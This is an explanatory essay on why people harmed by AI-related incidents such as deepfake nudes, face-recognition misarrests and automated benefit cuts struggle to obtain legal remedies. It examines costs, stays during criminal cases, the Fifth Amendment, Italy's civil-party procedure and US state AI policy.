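# Why people harmed by AI struggle to get a remedy, and which designs could work at scale

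## The steps from harm to remedy and what they cost

A legal remedy is what a harmed person obtains: money, the removal of content, a correction, or an order that makes someone stop. People now seek remedies for many harms in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays a part. A boy uses an undressing tool to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude. Police arrest the wrong man after a face-recognition match. Hiring software screens out older applicants, a state formula cuts someone's hours of home care, and a fraudster phones a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice. The United States has no general federal law on AI, so a person seeking a remedy there (the claimant, or "plaintiff" in US courts) has to fit the harm into law written for other problems, such as privacy, negligence, job discrimination or misleading advertising.

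Few of these harms seem to reach a judge. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) analysed 559 US federal court opinions in disputes where AI mattered. The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in the lawsuit itself, typically because a party had filed papers written by a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 22, under 5%, concerned discrimination or similar unfairness, while discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The comparison is rough because one coder matched the two sets of categories, many disputes end without a written opinion, and the search for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" could miss opinions that mentioned only an "algorithm". One reason for the gap may be that many of the opinions decided a preliminary question,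 such as whether the court had power over the defendant, before anyone had examined what the AI system did.

### Before the claim

A claim begins when someone notices a harm, but people harmed by software often see too little to notice. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, give the case of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only their own rejection, which could not prove discrimination without the pattern across all of them.

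Next, the person has to learn that AI played a part. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public found out in October 2018, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. For those twenty months, a resident who thought the police were treating her neighbourhood unfairly had no reason to ask whether an algorithm was involved.

The harmed person must then identify who is responsible. Some wrongdoers are hard to trace. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes bots on the messaging service Telegram that made fake sexual images and left little trace of the people who ran them. Telegram did not cooperate with police. In other cases the companies involved are not hiding, but there are too many that could be responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues,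 2025) describes AI supply chains in which one company's model feeds a second company's product inside a third company's service. The third company can blame the second, and the second can blame an update from the first, while the harmed person goes from one support desk to another.

Once claimants know who is responsible, they choose a forum, the body that will hear the complaint. Someone denied a loan by a lender's scoring model might write to the lender's complaints desk, go to a regulator or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles disputes outside court), or sue. The right forum can be hard to find. New York City has an agency that enforces its law on automated hiring tools, but 75% of the test calls that state auditors placed about such tools never reached it, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note on the audit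 by the law firm DLA Piper. Sometimes a contract determines the forum in advance. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge, so a user who accepted an app's terms may have given up the right to go to court without knowing it.

### From filing to payment

Every claimant must file within a limitation period, which is a set time after the harm. If the period is two years, a man whom police wrongly arrested in March 2024 has until March 2026 to file. The earlier steps usually use up some of that time, although some legal systems start counting only when the victim learns of the harm. Even when a claimant files on time, the court may impose a stay, a pause that often lasts until another case ends. For example, a victim's suit may wait while prosecutors try the same offender.

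Service is the formal delivery of court papers to the defendant, and a case cannot normally proceed without it. A claimant who knows only an app's name and a web form does not know whom to serve.

Jurisdiction is a court's power to decide a case against a particular defendant. Clearview AI, which sells a face-search service to police, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because its offices were in New York. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the court rejected this argument, but the claimants had to litigate it before they could pursue their privacy claims. US federal courts also require standing, meaning a concrete injury to the claimant herself; worry that a company might one day misuse her data may not count. A statute can also end a case early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms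 from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court applied it to bar claims over the algorithmic recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm.

A claimant who gets through all this needs proof, most of which is on the defendant's servers. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other, such as the score that a hiring tool gave an applicant. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a Catch-22 in which a claimant often cannot justify a request for access without the information she is asking for. They found 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program that prosecutors rely on, and judges declined to order disclosure in 21.

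The next step is judgment, the court's decision. A defendant who received the papers and did not respond can lose by default judgment, as when the operator of a fake-image site never answers and the judge orders it to pay. This can be the easiest kind of judgment to win and the hardest to collect, because the claimant still has to find a bank account, a house or a company that the court's officers can reach. Governments also struggle to collect. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, but the company has largely avoided paying, arguing that a US firm with no European office or customers is outside their jurisdiction. A private claimant with the same judgment would have fewer enforcement tools than those authorities.

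### Four kinds of cost

Claimants pay for lawyers, court fees and experts. Pi and Proctor point out that negligence suits need expensive investigation, which often costs more when the negligence concerns software. Claims also take time, and much of that depends on the court's pace. A claimant who will eventually win $10,000 may need it this month for rent.

Effort includes the phone calls, screenshots and forms, and the hours spent working out which agency does what. A self-represented claimant (one without a lawyer) saves the legal fee but takes on more of this work, as when a tenant challenging an automated screening score spends her evenings reading procedural rules. Effort also grows when the process goes wrong. Pi and Proctor quote the scholar Sara Ahmed on formal complaints: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled".

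Besides legal fees, people who seek a remedy may face publicity, retaliation and having to relive the harm in front of strangers. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) includes an interview with a 23-year-old university student, given the pseudonym Riya. Fellow students circulated sexually explicit images with her face on them. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya wanted legal help but did not seek it, because she believed the police could not identify the culprits and feared that a complaint would attract the press, spread the harm further and provoke retaliation. A stronger legal claim would not have eased either concern.

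### Whether a claim is worth bringing

A simple test puts these pieces together:

chance of winning × share collectable × value − cost

Suppose a claim is worth $10,000, with a 50% chance of winning, 60% of any award collectable, and $15,000 in costs. It would bring in 0.5 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $3,000 on average, so the claimant would lose an average of $12,000 by bringing it. At those odds and costs, a claim would have to be worth $50,000 to break even. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would probably decline the case, because the expected fee is $1,000 and the work costs $15,000.

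Now suppose that 1,000 people with the same claim sue together in one case, called a group claim. The larger case costs $1.5 million, or $1,500 per member. Each member still expects $3,000, so each gains $1,500 on average. The group breaks even at 500 members. Yu and Hutson counted 37 opinions in which individuals sued as a group. One was *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a case over automated phone calls in which each person's loss was probably too small to justify suing alone. Group claims are not always available, because a US court must first certify that the members' claims are alike enough. Yu and Hutson note that certification is harder for algorithmic discrimination, which tends to affect people in scattered and individual ways.

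Legislators can also change how much a claimant stands to gain or lose. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law that a claimant can receive without proving the size of the loss, such as the $1,000 that Illinois's biometric privacy law sets for a negligent violation. They raise the value of small claims and reduce the evidence a claimant needs. Fee-shifting, a rule that makes the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, can increase a claimant's expected loss. Suppose the defendant in the single claim above also spends $15,000. If the claimant wins, she can add her own $15,000 to the award, which is worth $4,500 on average after the 50% chance of winning and the 60% collection rate. If she loses, she owes the defendant's $15,000, or $7,500 on average. Her expected loss rises from $12,000 to $15,000. If only a winning claimant can recover legal costs, as is mostly the case in practice under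 some US civil-rights statutes, her expected loss falls to $7,500.

The share of an award that a claimant can collect matters as much as the chance of winning. Someone who sues an operator that has vanished has a nearly 100% chance of winning a default judgment but can collect almost none of it, so the expected recovery is near zero.

The test is crude. A claimant can stop partway and save the remaining costs, and Cen and colleagues find that many AI cases end in settlement or dismissal before trial, so few people risk the full amount. Exposure has no market price. Someone like Riya may mind it so much that no award would make up for it, while another claimant may sue knowing she will lose money because she wants a public finding. The test also assumes a single claimant who seeks money. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, argue that private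 law as a whole rests on this model, and that regulators who copy it for new technologies will find its remedies inadequate.

### Recourse, repair, reparation, prevention

Hopkins and colleagues offer a wider list of responses to harm. Recourse is action by either the responsible party or the harmed person that stops the harm. Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the person to their earlier state. Reparation compensates for the harm, and prevention keeps it from happening.

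They illustrate recourse, repair, reparation and prevention with a hypothetical hospital. A company updates its speech-to-text model, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms when doctors with certain accents dictate notes. A second company's model uses the notes to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The estimates become less accurate, and doctors respond too slowly to patients in danger. Recourse could mean the hospital switching off the sepsis model. Repair would mean correcting the speech model, and reparation would mean a discount for the hospital or damages for a patient. Prevention would mean testing before each update and disclosing updates along the chain.

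On this account, these steps depend on consensus and achievability. The necessary parties must agree to the response, or someone must effectively compel them, and the response must be physically, technically and legally possible. Market structure affects both. A single company that owns the whole chain can find and fix the fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit fault or pay, and a hospital that depends on its bundle can hardly leave. Many small competitors would give refunds faster, but a hospital that switched to a rival sepsis model might find that the new model relied on the same faulty transcripts. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how redress can fail but not how often.

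The word "recourse" in the list causes confusion because computer scientists often use it for advice that helps a person get a better decision next time, such as "pay down this debt and reapply". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse in that sense, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. A rejected borrower who wants the refusal withdrawn is contesting it.

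Three of the four responses can help someone who has already been harmed. An order to stop or the removal of an image is recourse, a corrected record is repair, and money is reparation. The fourth, prevention, does not help that person, but Pi and Proctor think governments have put most of their effort there. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI much as older law regulates product safety, with requirements that high-risk systems must meet before sale. The first draft, in 2021, gave affected people no complaint route of their own; legislators added one later, after criticism. The British government included "contestability and redress" among the AI principles in its 2023 white paper, but acknowledged in guidance to regulators the next year that this principle had notably fewer standards and examples of good practice than the others.

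Pi and Proctor do not oppose prevention, but they argue that even strict rules let some harm through. If a government collects reports of AI incidents without offering any route to redress, they say, it gets useful data but leaves victims without help, and the burden falls hardest on people with the least money, time and expertise. They give examples but do not measure how much effort goes into prevention and how much into redress, so their claim that the two are out of balance is a judgement, though a reasonable one. A right to redress can also be too limited to use. EU data protection law already lets people contest certain automated decisions, but *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) warns that this right may be useless in practice to someone who cannot get information about how the decision was made.

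### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues studied what people get when they do push back. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "protest", added cases from two earlier academic collections and the press, and found 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases showed them nothing new. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

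Organisations mostly resisted, in six ways: they denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them and where, defended the algorithm as the right choice, kept its workings secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. When a user of an eating-disorder charity's chatbot reported harmful advice, a vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, and acknowledged the problem only after others confirmed it. When a formula cut home-care hours for nearly half of recipients in Arkansas, officials defended it by pointing to the people whose hours had gone up. Even a denial that later fails raises the claimant's costs in the test above because, as Pi and colleagues observe, the claimant has meanwhile spent time and money proving that the harm was real.

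Disputes led to payments or restored benefits for individuals, withdrawal or repair of the system, or changes in law or policy, though some produced little or nothing. These outcomes came in no set order, and a company sometimes changed its practice before any complainant had received a remedy.

Four disputes ended within the year they began. They concerned the eating-disorder chatbot, a South Korean chatbot called Lee-Luda, Stanford University's algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines, and the formula that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, it was clear which institution had caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. British ministers, for example, could go back to teachers' grades.

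*K.W. v. Armstrong*, in Idaho, was not so easy. The state had cut the care budgets of people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They wanted to see the formula behind the cuts, but the state called it a trade secret. They argued instead that, whatever the formula contained, the state had denied them a fair chance to contest its results. That argument succeeded, and in 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement for the formula. By 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho still had not fully put it in place. Pi and colleagues conclude that clear attribution of harm matters most at the start, that the power to enforce matters most after a win, and that strength in one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

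The sample consists of 43 disputes that somebody reported, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. It leaves out unreported cases, such as people who gave up after two unanswered emails.

### Who holds a right in US state policy

The Idaho claimants relied on the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer AI policies add anything to that guarantee. It analyzes 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina. It also draws on interviews with nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI, five interviewed before the council released its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after. For each North Carolina provision on the state's own AI systems, the paper records whether the provision was binding in September 2026, and whether it created a duty for an agency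 or a right that an affected person could invoke.

A document can require an agency to act without giving people a right to enforce that duty. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework requires agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but it disclaims any right enforceable against the state. An agency that forgets to send the notice answers to its superiors, and the person who should have received it cannot enforce the requirement. Gaikwad and colleagues found that duties to list and monitor AI systems were in force, but no instrument in effect gave a person an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. The roadmap recommends a public feedback channel and staff who would take up problems, with dates into late 2027, but one council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates".

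Their explanation is mostly about authority and staffing. A governor can order agencies to make an inventory, but a right to sue requires legislation, and two relevant bills have been in committee since 2025. An inventory also fits into an existing office's routine, while a complaints process needs new staff with the power to change decisions.

A benefits claimant in North Carolina can still appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts. But someone who does not know that software shaped the decision has little reason to raise the software's role on appeal. The finding is also narrower than the number of documents suggests. Each of the other 18 states is represented by a single report, which cannot show what other rules that state has, and the interviewers spoke to no residents.

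Rules on notice have proved easy to remove. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the requirements for inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. Colorado has gone further than North Carolina. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 gives consumers notice, correction and human review of important automated decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a consumer whose request for correction goes unanswered cannot sue the company under that law.

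## How criminal cases hold up civil claims in New Jersey and Detroit

Colorado consumers will depend on one official to enforce their rights. People whose harm may also be a crime can sue, but they often depend on officials too. The same events can lead to a criminal case, which a prosecutor brings to punish an offender, and a civil case, which the claimant brings to get a remedy. When the two overlap, the criminal case usually takes priority. A teenager suing over a fake nude image may need facts that only a suspect can give her. A man police arrested by mistake may have to wait for his prosecution to end before he can sue over it.

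### Doe v. K.G.

On 20 October 2023, Westfield High School in New Jersey told the parents of a 15-year-old girl that a boy had allegedly used an AI tool to turn clothed photos of their daughter and other girls into fake nudes, which he shared on Snapchat. The girl later sued as "Jane Doe", and the boy appears in the court papers as K.G. According to the complaint, as reported in TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024), his father called her mother that same day to discuss what his son had done. Doe therefore knew from the start whom to hold responsible, whereas most victims never discover who made their images, according to Louk's *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026).

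The family cooperated with the police. On 24 January 2024, officers told them that the police could not pursue charges at that time because K.G. and other potential witnesses had refused to talk or hand over their devices, and because the police could not use what the school had gathered. Some months earlier, Westfield's mayor and police chief had said that the school's interviews with students were inadmissible in court because administrators had conducted them without a parent or lawyer present. Doe complained that, as a result, the police never found out how far the images had spread or whether anyone had deleted them. None of the Westfield boys faced a criminal charge, according to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station.

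Doe sued K.G. in federal court on 2 February 2024, partly under two federal statutes listed in a law firm's note on the case, Connell Foley's *Karen Randall Quoted in NJLJ Story Concerning "Deepfake" Porn* (2024). One lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images without consent. The other, 18 U.S.C. § 2255, lets victims of certain sexual offences against children, including offences involving child-abuse images, claim $150,000 in statutory damages. Louk reports that Doe demanded $150,000 per image, while Moen's *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (2024) reports $150,000 for each time someone shared one. If K.G. shared three images ten times each, Doe's demand would be $450,000 by Louk's account and $4.5 million by Moen's.

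She got one remedy quickly. About two weeks after she filed, a judge ordered K.G. not to view or share the images, reveal her identity, or delete anything from his phone or computer. The ban on deletion protected evidence that the police had never obtained. But the order could not retrieve copies that other students might have kept.

The claim for money moved more slowly. In December 2024, ten months into the suit, Doe was still asking the court's permission to add K.G.'s parents and a second family as defendants. Law360's *AI Deepfake Teen Victim Seeks ‘Novel’ Parental Duty, Defendant Says* (2024) reported that K.G. opposed the request, arguing that it would impose a "novel" and "fundamentally unfair" duty on parents to answer for everything their child does with technology. Doe probably made the request partly because a schoolboy is unlikely to have $150,000, so a judgment against him alone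 might be worth little until he is an adult with a salary, if then.

In October 2025, Doe's lawyer, Shane Vogt, still described the suit against K.G. as a case he was "involved in" when he spoke to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. He said confidentiality protections limited what he could say. By then Doe had filed a second suit, against the app's makers. Louk calls the suit against K.G. a partial success because Doe had pursued an identified person close to home, but he mentions no judgment, settlement or payment. The only remedy these accounts describe is the February 2024 order.

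### Silence

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime. They can rely on it in a civil case, even if no prosecutor has charged them, provided they reasonably fear prosecution.

In a suit like Doe's, the protection takes effect during discovery, when the claimant's lawyer sends written questions, asks for documents and takes sworn testimony. If the lawyer asks K.G. which photos and app he used and who received the results, each answer could be evidence of an offence, so he may decline to give it. His friends may also decline if they forwarded an image. Vogt told Indicator that roughly this happened. Because some of Doe's claims were under federal child-pornography statutes, he said, people invoked the Fifth Amendment and it became "extremely difficult to get information out of anybody". He also said that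 his client had initially sued to find out what had happened and which images the boys had used, but their silence kept that information from her, and money could not replace it.

Leaving out the child-pornography claims would probably not have solved this. The protection depends on whether an answer could expose the speaker to prosecution, and truthfully answering "did you make this picture?" carries the same risk in a privacy suit. K.G. also did not have to concede that he had committed a crime. His lawyer argued in 2024 that no state or federal law prohibited such images, WPG Talk Radio reported, but a defendant who believes that can still reasonably fear that a prosecutor will disagree. Since May 2025, knowingly publishing such an image has been a specific federal crime, which gives people who do it now more reason to stay silent.

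A criminal jury may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as a sign of guilt, but in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) the US Supreme Court allowed silence to count against a party in a civil case. If a claimant has other evidence that the defendant made the image and he refuses to answer, the judge or jury may infer that his answer would have hurt him. Courts are more careful about drawing this inference when the silent person is a witness and not a party.

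Inference from K.G.'s silence helps a court answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether he made the images, but it cannot supply the names of the six people who have copies or the web address of the tool. A claimant who mainly wants an award may therefore be able to rely on inference, but one who wants every copy deleted needs that information.

Waiting may not help the victim either. Congress has removed the limitation period for new § 2255 claims, so she can sue in her thirties over something that happened at fifteen. But federal felonies involving child-abuse images also have no time limit for prosecution. Federal prosecutors rarely charge children, and the practical risk to a former schoolboy may fade, but he may always have a legal reason to stay silent. A prosecutor can remove that reason by granting immunity, which means promising not to use his answers against him, but a civil claimant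 cannot.

### Evidence in someone else's file

Even when the authorities do gather the facts, a claimant may have trouble getting them. Police and prosecutors generally keep their files closed while a case is open, and state laws usually keep juvenile court records confidential afterwards. These rules protect young offenders from a permanent public record, and often protect their victims too. But a claimant may have to ask a court for a chat log or phone search that the police finished analysing a year earlier.

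Entries on PacerMonitor, a service that tracks US court cases, show how a request for juvenile records can slow a suit. In a federal civil case in Massachusetts, also brought by a "Jane Doe", one side had asked for access to such records. On 3 April 2025 the judge gave the district attorney's office until 4 May to respond. On 15 April the parties jointly asked for more time to finish discovery, and the court extended the deadline to 8 August. Nothing in the entries connects that case to AI, but someone suing a classmate who used an undressing tool on them would have to make the same kind of request.

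Unlike Doe, families in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, had a completed prosecution. Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School made about 350 sexually explicit fake images of at least 59 girls, according to the families' complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises. The families say that in November 2023 someone used the state's anonymous Safe2Say Something line to report that a student was making AI nudes of classmates, and that the school interviewed the student, who denied it. A detective recorded a similar account from the head of the school in an affidavit that Fortune (2024) described. The families say that staff did not call the police, examine any device or warn parents, and that the boys continued until at least May 2024. A parent reported the images to the police on 29 May.

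The two boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children and to conspiracy, according to the complaint. The families sued the school, the boys, the boys' parents and ten unnamed AI companies in June, about two years after the police report. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reported the filing. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the school asked the court in July to dismiss the case, arguing that it had met its legal duties. Thirteen of the girls and 18 parents filed a revised complaint on 23 November.

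A guilty plea makes the boys' part much easier to prove, and someone who has pleaded guilty to an act has less to fear from describing it. But the families still do not know which AI companies to sue. They expect to learn that in discovery, two and a half years after the police began investigating. A prosecutor can convict a boy of making an image without establishing whose software he used, so the criminal case may never have produced that information, which the families need most. If the school wins its motion, the families will also lose discovery from the school.

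### When the civil case has to stop

In most US civil cases, judges can decide whether to pause a suit while a related prosecution runs. They weigh the harm of delay to the claimant against the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience and the public interest. They can pause only part of a case, for example by postponing the defendant's testimony while the claimant collects documents from others.

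Congress took away that choice for child victims. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3509(k), part of a law on the treatment of child victims and witnesses, a child's civil case for damages over an injury "shall be stayed" if "a criminal action is pending" over the same occurrence, with the child as the victim. The pause lasts until the trial court has finished with the criminal case. Nobody may mention the civil claim during the prosecution, which stops a defence lawyer from using it to suggest that the child invented the abuse for money.

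The rule did not apply in Westfield because no one was prosecuted. If the police had charged K.G., Doe might have had to put her suit on hold. That is uncertain because the law generally does not treat juvenile court proceedings as criminal prosecutions. This question would come up often, because many people who make fake nudes of classmates are children. The rule would apply more clearly if an adult were prosecuted. If a girl's 19-year-old neighbour made the images and was prosecuted, a jury's conviction would make her civil case easier to prove, but until then she could not take sworn statements for it.

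### The Salesforce stay

A much older dispute, unrelated to AI, shows how long such delays can last. A girl known as G.G. was 13 when a trafficker advertised her on Backpage, a classified-ads website that the US government shut down in 2018. In March 2020 she sued Salesforce, a business-software company, alleging that it helped Backpage grow and profited from it. Salesforce says it was only a software vendor. A judge dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and a trial was set for September 2026, according to *'This Is Just a Delay'* (2026), a Law.com report.

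On 10 March 2026, Chief Judge Virginia Kendall stayed G.G.'s case and six others under 18 U.S.C. § 1595(b)(1), a statute on trafficking victims with nearly the same wording as § 3509(k). She did not need to decide Salesforce's argument under § 3509(k). Her order, the Northern District of Illinois' *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2026), explains that § 1595 requires a stay if a criminal case is pending, it arises from the same occurrence as the civil claim, and the claimant is a victim of that occurrence.

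The criminal case was the prosecution of Michael Lacey, one of Backpage's founders. Salesforce was not a defendant in it, the charges did not include trafficking, and the indictment did not name G.G. None of this prevented a stay, because Kendall held that a nationwide scheme could be a single "occurrence" and that the indictment's conspiracy count described only some of the victims. She also noted that other courts had granted stays that no prosecutor had requested.

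G.G.'s suit is stayed until the trial court finally resolves the conspiracy count, and there is no date by which that must happen. In 2023 a jury convicted Lacey on one money-laundering count and failed to agree on 84 others. He has appealed the conviction, and the government intends to retry him on the 84 counts after the appeal. By the date of the order, G.G. had been suing for six years. If she had been due $150,000 in 2020 and received it without interest in 2026, it would have been worth about $112,000 in 2020 terms, at a discount rate of 5% a year.

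Other stays have affected people even further removed from the prosecution. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a suit by ten women against a man named Daniel Fitzgerald. A lower court had paused it because of the prosecution of someone else, the fashion executive Peter Nygard. The women had to wait even though Nygard was still in Canada awaiting extradition, according to Law Commentary's *Sex Trafficking Victims Must Wait for Criminal Trial Results*. Defendants do not always welcome a stay, and Fitzgerald himself had appealed against this one. The trafficking statute also counts an investigation as a criminal action (Counsel Stack, *18 U.S.C. § 1595*), so a claimant's suit can be paused before anyone is charged.

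The closest parallel to fake nude images is *Doe v. Mindgeek* (2021), which Kendall cites. A man allegedly filmed his girlfriend in sexual acts while she was a minor and posted the videos on several pornographic websites. She sued him and the companies that owned the sites. While prosecutors pursued him, a California court stayed her whole case, including her claims against the companies. If a victim of an undressing tool made a trafficking claim, or if § 3509(k) applied, prosecuting the person who uploaded her photo could also suspend her case against the business that processed it.

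### Why stays exist and who pays for them

Serious reasons support putting the criminal case first. Civil discovery is broader than criminal discovery, so a defendant could use it to question the prosecution's witnesses and learn its evidence early. According to an earlier decision quoted in Kendall, Congress wanted to let prosecutors try cases "unfettered by the complications of civil discovery". Putting the criminal case first may also spare a child from giving her account in two proceedings at once. The defendant does not have to choose between answering a civil claim and protecting himself at trial. A conviction may also leave the civil court with little to decide beyond the sum owed.

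These benefits go mostly to the prosecutor, the public and sometimes the defendant, while the claimant has to wait. During the delay, witnesses forget things and companies close. A fifteen-year-old claimant may have finished university before her lawyer can question anyone. G.G.'s lawyer, Tommy Fibich, said he struggled to find the words to tell her there would be no trial that year. He suspected Salesforce made its request partly because the trial date was approaching. Kendall accepted that Congress had not meant to help defendants delay civil cases, but she had no discretion to refuse the request once the statutory conditions were met.

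The argument for staying a civil case is strongest when the same person is the defendant in both cases and the criminal trial is near. It is much weaker for a company that no prosecutor has charged and that holds the relevant documents on its own servers. A judge with discretion could let a victim collect a company's payment records and emails while postponing the suspect's testimony, but a mandatory stay prevents her from collecting those documents. An order to preserve evidence, like the one Doe obtained against K.G., places almost no burden on the prosecution and would prevent some of it from being lost.

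### Claiming damages inside the criminal trial

Several European legal systems avoid the conflict between criminal and civil cases by joining them. In Italy a victim can enter a criminal trial as a civil party and ask the same judges for damages. She can use the evidence the police and prosecutor have collected, and does not need to start a separate civil case that a court would have to pause. In the United States a criminal court can order a convicted offender to pay restitution, but the victim is not a party to the trial and cannot bring her own claim there.

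Giorgia Meloni, now Italy's prime minister, used the Italian procedure over fake pornographic videos that put her face on actresses' bodies. She reported the videos in April 2020, while she was a member of parliament, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Hard video with Giorgia Meloni's face, the prime minister*. The postal police, who handle online crime, traced the upload through a telephone account and concluded that a 40-year-old man from Sassari, in Sardinia, had made the videos, L'Unione Sarda reported. The account was in his father's name, and prosecutors charged both men with defamation. Meloni joined the trial as a civil party and asked for €100,000, which her lawyer said she would give to a fund for women who had suffered violence, according to ANSA's *Meloni called to testify at trial into fake porn video* (2024).

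The procedure spared her most of the steps that were so burdensome for Doe. She did not have to identify the uploader herself or depend on his cooperation. But it was slow. In March 2024 the court called her to testify that July, more than four years after her report. She eventually gave evidence by video link from her office.

Meloni's claim also depended on what happened to each defendant. The judge suspended the father's case and put him on probation at an association for blind people, while the son's trial continued, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Hard video with the face of Prime Minister Meloni*. An Italian court that ends a case through probation generally makes no ruling on damages, so a victim who wants more than the probation programme provides has to go to a civil court. Delay can also end a prosecution, because Italian crimes become time-barred. But if a trial court has already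 convicted the defendant and awarded damages, appeal judges who declare the crime time-barred still decide the civil part. Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale (2026), has considered the provision that requires this.

Under the Italian procedure, a civil party needs a criminal case to join. The procedure would have done little for Doe, because Westfield's police brought no charges. It is also hard to use against an app or website if prosecutors haven't charged its operators. Meloni's claim in Sassari was against the two men, and the site that had hosted the videos for months was in the United States.

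### Robert Williams and the favourable-ending rule

When the state prosecutes the wrong person, the criminal case against him holds up his own civil claim. In October 2018 a thief took five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Investigators ran a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked Williams out of a set of photos. On 9 January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

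Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams two weeks later but could still charge him again. He sued Detroit in April 2021, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan. In a June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. It also agreed to review cases back to 2017 in which officers had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

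The early end of his prosecution mattered because US law generally makes people wait for a criminal case to end before they can pursue a civil claim over it. People who claim that officials prosecuted them without good grounds must first show that the case ended in their favour. In *McDonough v. Smith* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a claim that a prosecutor had fabricated evidence, and held that the limitation period starts only when the criminal case ends. Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a convicted person cannot win damages that would imply the conviction was wrong until a court or other authority has set it aside.

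Courts hold up these civil claims for two main reasons. A civil jury could decide that the police had no grounds to suspect a man while a criminal jury was deciding whether to convict him, and the two verdicts might contradict each other. Convicted people could also use damages suits to reopen their convictions without going through the normal appeals.

Until 2022, many courts required people suing for malicious prosecution to show that their criminal case had ended in a way that indicated innocence. They often could not show this when prosecutors had dropped the charges without explanation. In *Thompson v. Clark* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the case need only have ended without a conviction. This helps people misidentified by software, because a prosecutor who discovers the mistake may withdraw the charge without giving a reason.

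A claim over the arrest alone can have an earlier deadline. Under *Wallace v. Kato* (2007), the limitation period for a claim over a warrantless arrest starts once a judge or other court official orders the person's detention, even if the prosecution has years to go. Michigan allows three years. Suppose police arrest a man in January 2024 on a false match, a magistrate detains him the next day, and the case lasts until March 2027. His claim over the arrest expires in January 2027, so he must file it while he is still a defendant, and the judge will probably stay it until the criminal case is over. The limitation period for his claim over the prosecution starts in March 2027 and ends in March 2030. A self-represented claimant who assumes he should wait for the verdict before suing over anything would lose the claim over the arrest.

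The rule is hardest on people who plead guilty to something they did not do. A man in jail on a false match may plead guilty to a minor charge so that he can go home that day. He then usually cannot sue over the case until he gets the conviction overturned. Prosecutors may also offer to drop a charge if the accused promises not to sue, and someone with rent due and a job at risk has strong reasons to agree. The Supreme Court held in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987) that courts can enforce such a promise.

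Williams avoided all of this because the charge against him was dismissed within two weeks, but his settlement still came nearly four and a half years after his arrest. He also had an advantage over Doe in suing a city, which keeps records, has to answer discovery requests and can pay a settlement. He could therefore expect to collect close to 100% of any award, which counts in the test of whether a claim is worth bringing.

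Some claimants in Detroit cannot establish that software was involved. In 2025 another resident, LaDonna Crutchfield, sued over a January 2024 arrest that she blamed on face recognition. The police department denied that officers had used it in her case.

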